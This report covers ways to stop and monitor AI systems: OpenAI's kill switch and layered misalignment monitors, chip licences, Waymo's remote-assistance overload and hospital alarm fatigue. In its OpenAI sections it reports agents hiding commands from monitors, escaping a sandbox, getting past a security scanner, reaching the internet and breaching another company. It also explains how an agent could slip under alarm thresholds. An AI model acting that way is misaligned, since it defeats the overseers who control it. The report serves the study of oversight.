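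Those 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor has decided to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet from an environment that should have prevented it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

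Control Room would have helped with part of this. If the reviewer had ordered a stop immediately, model output would have ended within 19 minutes of the breach. But OpenAI says it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A team that used the full 30 minutes would have stopped the model after about 46 minutes, and Control Room's delay would account for just over 1% of that time. Control Room also would not have settled the confusion about whether to stop the run at all.

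A monitor that could stop jobs itself would not have to wait for a person to act. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI has said it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. But the hypothetical monitor that flagged 95 bad runs and 10,000 good ones would stop about 105 good jobs for every bad one. Pausing a job would do less damage than ending it, much as a drone does less damage by hovering than by landing. OpenAI's post mentions pausing as well as stopping.

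Outsiders cannot yet judge how well any of this works. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results under different operating conditions, how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many false alerts led to a stop, so the 35-second figure is the company's own. An independent test would be most useful with the network overloaded or part of the system down, when a stop may be most urgent and slowest. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a model that was trying to evade them.

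### The cost of failing closed

A service that fails closed adds its own outages to those of the systems that depend on it, because every job that needs its permission has to wait until it is back up. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the engines are also up 99.9% of the time and fail independently of the service, research stops for about 17.5 hours a year. Raising the service's availability to 99.99% would cut its own share to about 53 minutes, but the last fraction of a percent is usually the hardest to gain.

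Caching reduces the loss because an engine can keep working through a short outage on a permission it already holds, but it also delays every stop. Suppose the 8.8 hours consist of five-minute outages, and each engine requests a new permission only when the old one expires. On average, a permission has half its life left when an outage begins.

| How long a permission lasts | Longest delay before a stop takes effect | Work refused in a year |
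|---|---|---|
| No cache | none | 8.8 hours |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 22 minutes |

Caching permission for half a minute would help a great deal with interruptions of a few seconds, but it does little for availability if outages last five minutes. Permission that lasted long enough to save most of the lost work would also prevent a quick stop.

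Engineers can better balance fast stops against tolerance for outages by having the engine renew its permission well before it expires. If permissions last ten minutes but the engine renews every five seconds, a stop normally takes effect within five seconds, and a five-minute outage interrupts nothing. This requires many more requests to the service. Only the ten-minute limit is guaranteed, because an engine that loses contact with the service can run until its permission expires, and the loss of contact may be part of the emergency. OpenAI says it is working to reduce its delay to zero. If it does this by removing the cache, even a one-second outage will cause refusals.

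Earlier outages at OpenAI, none of which involved Control Room, show how caches and permissions can go wrong. In December 2024 the company deployed a new telemetry service without checking the load it would put on the servers that manage its computing clusters. According to OpenAI's write-up, stored copies of network addresses kept other services running for a time, but they also delayed the visible failures, hiding the problem from engineers long enough for the faulty rollout to continue.

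A permission service can also keep running but give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025) describes a mistake in permission settings that removed features from some business and education customers, in most cases for over two hours. Access returned gradually as caches cleared. Some features that customers had turned off also came on. Failing closed doesn't protect against a mistaken "yes", because it blocks access only when the service gives no answer.

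Restarting also carries risks. In another incident, a protective mechanism paused some of OpenAI's scheduling while automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and removed several inference engines from service. OpenAI reports about 30 minutes of disruption. Similarly, after a permission service outage, thousands of waiting jobs might send requests to resume at the same moment.

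These drawbacks put pressure on operators to make exceptions. During an outage, researchers have idle chips and a deadline, and the danger that the rule guards against is probably absent that day. An override would get everyone working again. The drone owner who received constant false alarms was advised to disable the check temporarily, but a disabled check can stay off for years if nothing reminds people to turn it back on. With an override in place, the service no longer fails closed, and a stop order may have no effect on the exempted job.

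Banning exceptions may only lead people to make them informally. It would be safer to make each one expire unless someone renews it, and to page a second person whenever anyone uses one. OpenAI could also keep the list of exempted jobs outside Control Room, so staff can still read it during an outage.

### AI chips that need a renewed licence

Control Room governs only jobs that use OpenAI's own engines. Someone who stole a model could run it on other computers, and a company that saw no need for such a system would not build one. Partly for this reason, some people propose building the stop into the hardware. In September 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, proposed real-time kill switches in the computers that run AI (Dataconomy, 2025). According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he also called for better ways to observe what AI systems do.

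A kill switch works only if the order to stop reaches the chip. A chip with a renewable licence would need no such order, because it would stop, or slow down sharply, unless it kept receiving permission to run. The licence would be a short digital message that named one chip and set a limit, either a date or an amount of computation. Before accepting it, the chip would check for a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key could produce. The key holder could stop the chip by not renewing its licence. A limit on computation would have an advantage over a date, because an owner might set the chip's clock back.

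The length of the licence involves the same trade-off as Control Room's cache, but over a much longer period. A chip with a 30-day licence could run for up to 30 days after the key holder decided to stop it, about 74,000 times as long as Control Room's maximum delay. Such a licence might work against an owner who broke an agreement over several months, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that was copying files. A one-day licence would shorten the delay, but an outage of more than a day at the issuing office would shut down every chip it served.

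Who controls the key may be the hardest thing to agree on. Chip makers could install the mechanism at the factory, but a maker that also held the key could switch off its customers' machines. If a government held it, foreign buyers would have good reason to look for other suppliers. Several parties could share control, for example if each licence needed signatures from any three of five key holders. Renewals could then continue even if two holders lost their keys or refused to sign, and no holder could issue a licence alone.

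Sharing the key would not resolve the other objections. A thief who obtained enough of the keys could issue unlimited licences. Owners have physical access to their chips and plenty of time to look for a way around the check, and the many chips already in use have no such check. A licence also covers a chip whatever it computes, so withholding one would stop a hospital's image analysis as well as a dangerous training run. Failed renewals would also stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. If a million chips renewed every month and one renewal in 10,000 failed, 100 chips would stop each month. Large training runs use thousands of chips together, and one that stops can hold up the rest. The failure rate in this example is a guess because nobody has measured one. As far as is publicly known, no AI company or government was using renewable chip licences as a safety control in November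 2026.

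## Driverless cars and hospital monitors that sent people too many signals

Waymo's driverless taxis also sometimes stop and send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go on, and they stay still until someone answers. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Each request was reasonable, but the waiting cars blocked streets and delayed an ambulance.

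### When a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote workers answer specific requests from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which is enough only if most cars need no help most of the time.

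Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, a junction where every driver stops and then goes in turn. Sometimes a car first sends a worker a request to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid rides in driverless cars, that workers usually answer promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

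The power cut followed a fire at an electrical substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo detected dark traffic lights from noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 17:00, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55 and began parking or recalling its cars.

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of almost two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some were unrelated to dark traffic lights, since the count also includes cars stuck in traffic jams. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

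Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, but the city has reported some delays. An ambulance sent out at 17:14 met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks its staff were too busy to record them all.

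Firefighters and dispatchers have a hotline for such cases, and it became overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests. The hotline should have served as a backup when remote assistance failed, but it failed at the same time, much as FirstEnergy's backup server did in 2003. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

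CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* offers another explanation, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when mobile phone service failed. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. The two causes need different remedies, because more staff cannot help a car that has no connection.

### Why the wait keeps growing

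Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day 12 requests arrive each minute, and most get an answer almost at once. Then a power cut raises the number to 26. The workers can still answer only 20, so the queue grows by six cars every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
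| 10 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 60 | 360 | 18 minutes |
| 120 | 720 | 36 minutes |

If *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *c*, the wait after *t* minutes is (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c*. While *a* is larger than *c*, the wait keeps growing until every car in the fleet is in the queue, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. With all 829 cars in the queue, the wait would be about 41 minutes, and no Waymo car in the area would be moving.

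Two more workers would cut the wait after an hour from 18 minutes to five, and four more would prevent a lasting backlog. They would have to start within minutes, however, because a backlog takes time to clear even after requests slow down. If requests fell back to 12 a minute after an hour, the ten workers would need another 45 minutes to clear the 360 waiting cars. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service.

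The example also leaves out how the cars affect one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

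### Staffing for requests that arrive independently

If cars need help at random and independently of one another, a company can employ fewer people per car as its fleet grows and still answer promptly almost every day. Suppose each car needs help once an hour on average. A fleet of 100 cars then makes about 100 requests an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of 10. A fleet of 10,000 makes about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. To cover three standard deviations, the small fleet needs 30% spare capacity and the large one needs 3%.

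This saving depends on the cars needing help for unrelated reasons, such as a parked lorry in one street and a burst pipe in another. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason. If a third of the fleet requests help within a few minutes, the small fleet produces 33 requests and the large one 3,333, and the large fleet has less spare capacity per car. The problem will not show up in records from ordinary days, because the requests on those days are independent.

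A company whose AI agents ask people for approval could have the same problem. A change to one login page could make thousands of agents stop at once, each asking a person a sensible question.

### What Waymo and its regulators changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert that fires when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, which shortens the detection delay. It had also built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. The regional marker is probably the more valuable change, because in the queue example, halving the requests to 13 a minute would remove the backlog without any new staff. Waymo has not said how much the marker reduces requests in practice.

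Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, and a mistaken marker would affect every car in the region. Human checks can also fail, however. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the case and notes that no federal standards govern remote assistance. All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how close any of them is to its limit.

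At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had called for compulsory backup staff.

As far as is publicly known, no state or federal regulator has issued a finding on the cause of the December stoppages. In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions. They judged the answer responsive and approved an expansion of the service in August, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the December outage, but the staff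 ruled that road safety was a matter for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised and whether several of their cars were stuck at once, which is the right thing to ask when checking for a shared cause. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* defines immobilisation as a stop that ends with someone retrieving or driving the car. More than 96% of the December stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not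 count, however long the car had waited for an answer. The CPUC does collect data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

Waymo cars contributed to another large traffic jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the city's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for proof that such fleets can handle large incidents, and cited reports that the manual override for emergency crews had not worked as designed. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the DMV order that took Waymo off the state's freeways in November concerned construction zones. It was unrelated to the power cut.

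### Bedside alarms in hospitals

Waymo's staff received too many signals on one evening, but hospital nurses receive too many on every shift. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Nurses who hear many alarms that need no action may respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem hospital staff call alarm fatigue.

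*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the largest counts of hospital monitor alarms. Over 31 days, monitors in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Drew and colleagues checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and found that 89% were false.

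Other alarms are accurate but unnecessary, for example when a patient's heart rate rises briefly during a coughing fit. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work to measure how many alarms needed action (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, 2015). About 13% of alarms in intensive care needed action, compared with 1% on an ordinary ward. Nurses also responded more slowly when a patient had produced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The study did not assign alarms at random, so some of the delay may reflect good judgement. A nurse who has just seen that a child is well and kicking off a sensor has less reason to hurry.

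In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published an alert listing 98 reported incidents involving medical device alarms over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. In 36 of the 98, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off. The alert also cited 566 alarm-related deaths recorded in a US Food and Drug Administration database between 2005 and mid-2010. Both figures depend on hospitals and manufacturers sending in reports, so they probably leave out many cases and can't be used to calculate a rate. They also include cases where alarms were broken, inaudible or wrongly set, so alarm fatigue does not account for all of them.

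### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that happens on a ward. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

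Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true works badly, even though it feels fair. If 25% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 25% of all alarms, that person catches only a quarter of the real problems, and three-quarters of the alarms they answer are still false. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones should answer all of them if missing a problem would do enough harm, and none otherwise.

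Getty and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, found that people took longer to respond to a warning when a smaller share of warnings were true. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared a system that missed faults with one that raised false alarms. Misses mainly made people less willing to trust the system when it was silent. False alarms had this effect too, and also made people slower to act on an alarm, so they lost some of the benefit of having the system.

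Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and proposed a threshold below which an alarm does more harm than good. When the automation was right less than about 70% of the time, people tended to do worse with it than without it.

That figure is easy to misapply because "right" can mean several things. The hypothetical monitor whose alerts were more than 99% false still classified about 99.9% of all runs correctly, far above the proposed level. That level comes from experiments in which faults were much more common than misconduct by AI agents is likely to be. It also combines misses with false alarms, which affect people differently.

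An alert with 1% precision is worth checking if missing a real problem is more than 100 times as bad as having to make a check. By that standard, many very unreliable alarms deserve a response. But this holds only if people make the hundredth check as carefully as the first, and the experiments give good reason to doubt that they do.

Evidence from real workplaces is less consistent than evidence from laboratories. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied about 500 alerts warning US air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and no less likely to do so. Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar and often act before the alert arrives, so they don't depend on the alerts and lose little time to false ones.

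### Remedies that hospitals have tried

Many alarms end by themselves within seconds, so a short delay can remove them. For *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context* (2009), Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow observed an intensive care unit for 200 hours. Staff ignored 41% of the alarms, and another 36% led to no useful action. The researchers calculated that a 14-second delay before each alarm sounded would have removed half of these ignored or ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay two-thirds. They applied the delays to their records afterwards, so they could estimate how many alarms would have been removed but not how patients would have fared.

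In *Monitor Alarm Fatigue*, Graham and Cvach (2010) tested new alarm limits on a ward at Johns Hopkins Hospital. They changed the default settings and trained nurses to adjust the limits for each patient, and critical alarms fell by 43%. Because they made these changes at the same time, the study doesn't show how much the limits contributed.

The largest reduction in alarms came from changing their severity levels. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a trial on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center. Many heart rate alarms there had sounded at a "warning" level and reset themselves without anyone acting. The hospital moved the important ones up to a "crisis" level, which a nurse had to attend to, and silenced the rest. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and staff reported no resulting harm to patients.

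A lack of reported harm after alarms are reduced is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the reduction caused one extra missed emergency for every 1,000 days of patient care. A ward with 24 patients would provide 1,000 days of care in about six weeks, and it would still have a 37% chance of seeing no extra missed emergencies in that time. Showing that a system with fewer alarms is safe therefore takes data from many wards or many months, which a before-and-after comparison on one ward cannot provide.

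In aviation, an attempt to reduce false alarms also blocked a real warning. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. Air traffic control had a system that warned of aircraft flying too low, but it gave no warning because the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it to reduce nuisance alarms. The NTSB listed the restriction among the factors that contributed to the crash. The restriction had removed the false alarms as intended, and for months no incident revealed that it had removed real warnings too.

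When alarms share a cause, grouping them into one message works better than any of these remedies. Waymo's regional marker is a form of grouping, since one decision about a blackout replaces hundreds of questions about junctions. Grouping would help little on a hospital ward, where one patient's cough and another's loose sensor set off unrelated alarms.

### From nurses and pilots to people who review AI agents

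Students tend to answer fewer alarms as more of them prove false, and nurses probably do too, so people who review AI agents are unlikely to be immune. The size of the effect is much less certain. A nurse can look at the patient and know within seconds whether an alarm was real. A reviewer may have to read a long record of commands and still be unsure, so each false alarm takes more time and the reviewer has less chance to learn which alerts to trust. But an alert about an agent can come with an explanation and the relevant lines of the record, and a reviewer can often pause the agent while reading, which a nurse cannot do with a patient.

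Delays and higher alarm limits could also help an AI agent that was trying to avoid detection, because it might keep its activity just below a limit or finish before a delay ran out. Hospital monitors do not carry this risk, since a patient's heart does not adapt to the alarm settings. Delays and higher limits that work for accidental faults could therefore fail for deliberate ones.

Pilots, by contrast, train to climb immediately when a ground-proximity warning sounds in cloud or darkness, and to consider afterwards whether it was false. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that an alert is false follows similar reasoning, but allows much more time.

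A company could test its own reviewers instead of relying on studies of nurses. Airport security services insert images of weapons into real X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A company could likewise add staged cases of misconduct to its reviewers' queue, record how many they catch and how quickly, and repeat the test as the number of false alarms changes.

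## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and its customers' agents

OpenAI seems to have published the fullest account of AI models raising alerts about other AI models. Its staff use coding agents to write software and run experiments, often inside its own systems, and by March 2026 another model was reviewing nearly all of that work. OpenAI extended the monitoring in July, August and October, and now also sends alerts to some outside customers. Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how severe an alert about their own agents must be to page someone, or how soon a person responds, so outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's figures with another company's.

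### The first five months of alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to review 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company or the user intended. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

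By then the monitoring had covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. It had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the top level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. If there were 20 million runs, about one in 20,000 produced such an alert. Agents had hidden the content of commands from monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had not found a real case of sabotage, or of a model scheming to pursue its own aims.

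These figures show that the monitor made little work for people. They don't measure how much misconduct there was, because nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure this with confidence on ordinary traffic. The lack of top-level alerts could mean that no agent did anything very serious, or that the monitor failed to recognise it when one did.

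The best evidence for the monitor is that it flagged every case employees had reported on their own. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. A monitor that misses one case in ten would still catch ten in a row about 35% of the time, but 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Employees also report only what they notice, so an agent that concealed its conduct well might get past both them and the monitor. Comparing the monitor's flags with employees' reports would not reveal such a case.

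Another doubt is that a model used as a monitor may have the same blind spots as a closely related agent, or might decline to report a copy of itself. OpenAI's staff replied that they reviewed each run several times with different models, some of them older, and that most of the misconduct came from eagerness to finish a task. This answer is reasonable for the misconduct they had seen, but it would be weaker if models began to misbehave for other reasons.

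OpenAI said that the 0.1% of runs missing from its 99.9% figure, which would be about 20,000 of 20 million, came mostly from unusual or local set-ups. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, later tested the monitoring with OpenAI's agreement and found a much larger gap. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, about 10% of the coding traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. That is at least a hundred times the share OpenAI gave in March for an earlier period. The review was a three-week pilot of the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI could withhold details it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses the reviewers found.

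### A monitor that can pause a session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a monitor that can interrupt an agent. OpenAI built the monitor after trouble with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website.

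In another case the model got past a security scanner through several steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. Such a sequence is hard to catch by checking actions one at a time. An agent's job may include reading a customer file, compressing a file or opening a connection, but an agent that does all three in that order may be stealing data. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. If the agent appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

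Alerting the user has a clear advantage over alerting a central team, because the user knows the instructions and may need only a minute to see that the agent has broken them. There is also much less hurry, since the agent is paused while the user reads. However, the user is also the person who most wants the task finished, and may know little about security. If the user is asleep, the session waits until morning, so every false alarm at night delays the work by hours. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

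To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gave no numbers, and it noted that a model doesn't always repeat its misconduct in a replay.

The grading of the misses is also questionable. In one, without a good reason, the model explored other machines that were in use and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and did no damage. The outcome can therefore fairly be called minor, but a monitor has to be judged on whether it would have warned anyone if the command had worked.

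### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

A responder may read the record carefully and still not know whether an alert is true. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which dates from August 2026, requires responders to pause the activity in such cases. Without the rule, an unsure responder would often let an expensive run continue, because it is easy to see what a needless pause cost and who ordered it.

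Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts are true and that responders can settle half of each kind within the time limit. They pause ten real problems and dismiss 40 false alarms. Of the 50 unsettled alerts, ten are real. If the default is to continue, those ten problems continue. Under OpenAI's rule, responders pause all 50 unsettled cases, which stops the remaining ten problems but also causes 40 unnecessary pauses. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a pause is, and the disruption may be modest for an AI training run that can resume from a saved copy.

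OpenAI's written rule still relies on people to follow it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September, a month after OpenAI adopted the rule, the model in training that reached the internet kept running for about two and a half hours after the alert. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is now working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The safeguard would not help if a tired responder dismissed a true alert.

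Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity OpenAI monitors, according to an estimate from August. At that rate, 100,000 chips doing monitored work would need the equivalent of another 20,000 to monitor them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and to "these new monitoring systems", in a remark quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

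### The four layers introduced in October

A cheap first check can reduce that cost by selecting which runs get a full review. If a full review costs 20% as much as the run, reviewing a tenth of all runs costs about 2% as much as running them all. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes such a system, with layers numbered from 0 to 3 and a human response at the end. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after a July breach in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

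The system covers all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, guided by rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. It covers most workloads for somewhat weaker models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

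Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a model processes text, it computes many internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that has learned, usually from labelled examples, which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany a certain kind of behaviour. It needs little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations, and it can work even if the model writes nothing suspicious. OpenAI set its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms as a result, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The next layer receives the activity that the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest.

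Codex traffic inside OpenAI and reinforcement learning runs of the most capable models skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1, where a model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For this traffic, the check runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. Because a turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

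If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at Layer 2. It checks the purpose of the evaluation, since an attempted break-in may be part of a security test. It also reads the available transcripts, reconstructs the order of events, and can write and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where someone may need to intervene, and for alignment, where the conduct may be worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

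For sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning, Layer 3 compares the conversation with network logs, other telemetry and information from past incidents. A transcript mainly shows what an agent wrote and what its tools returned. A network log comes from different equipment, so it can reveal a connection the agent didn't mention. FirstEnergy's operators did the opposite in 2003, when they used their own alarm system to judge reports from outside. However, OpenAI's comparison comes after the reviewer and the investigator, so it seems to help only with cases they have already found suspicious.

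Each layer can drop real problems along with false alarms. OpenAI tunes the probes to pass on as many suspicious cases as possible. This makes sense because a later layer can correct a false alarm but can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped.

### How a random 5% helps to estimate misses

The random sample lets OpenAI find out what the probes miss. Suppose agents produce a million runs in a week and the probes flag 50,000 of them. A random 5% of the other 950,000, or 47,500 runs, also go to the reviewer. Investigators confirm 600 bad runs among the flagged runs and ten in the random sample.

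Each run in the sample represents 20 that the probes did not flag. The estimate is therefore:

missed bad runs = bad runs found in the sample / 0.05 = 10 / 0.05 = 200

On this estimate there were 800 bad runs, and the probes caught 600 of them, or 75%. Without the sample, OpenAI would have had 600 confirmed cases but would not have known whether the probes had missed 20 more or 2,000. The estimate is rough because chance has a large effect on a count as small as ten. A standard 95% range is about 100 to 370 missed runs, so the probes caught between 62% and 86% of the bad runs.

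The sample is much less informative about very rare misconduct, because it may easily contain no examples.

| Bad runs that the probes missed | Average number in a 5% sample | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |

Even if the sample turns up nothing in one week, the unflagged runs could still include ten serious cases. OpenAI could sample for longer, since if the probes missed ten cases every week, ten weeks of sampling would almost certainly catch at least one. But this works only if the models and the probes stay much the same over that time, and OpenAI changes both often. OpenAI could also take a larger sample, but the 5% sample in this example already nearly doubles the reviewer's work, from 50,000 runs to 97,500. That is still only about a tenth of the work of reviewing every run.

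The calculation is also valid only if the later layers can detect the bad runs they receive. If 100 runs involved a new kind of misconduct that neither the probes nor the reviewer could detect, about five would be in the sample, the reviewer would pass them all, and the estimate would not change. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes the sample because it is still studying whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes, so the sample can't be used to estimate what the reviewer misses there.

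Measuring how many problems the reviewer misses requires another way to identify them. People could read a random sample of the runs that the reviewer passed, or testers could plant problems and count how many trigger alerts. OpenAI audits its current traffic and tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two related models, but part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had tuned for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates.

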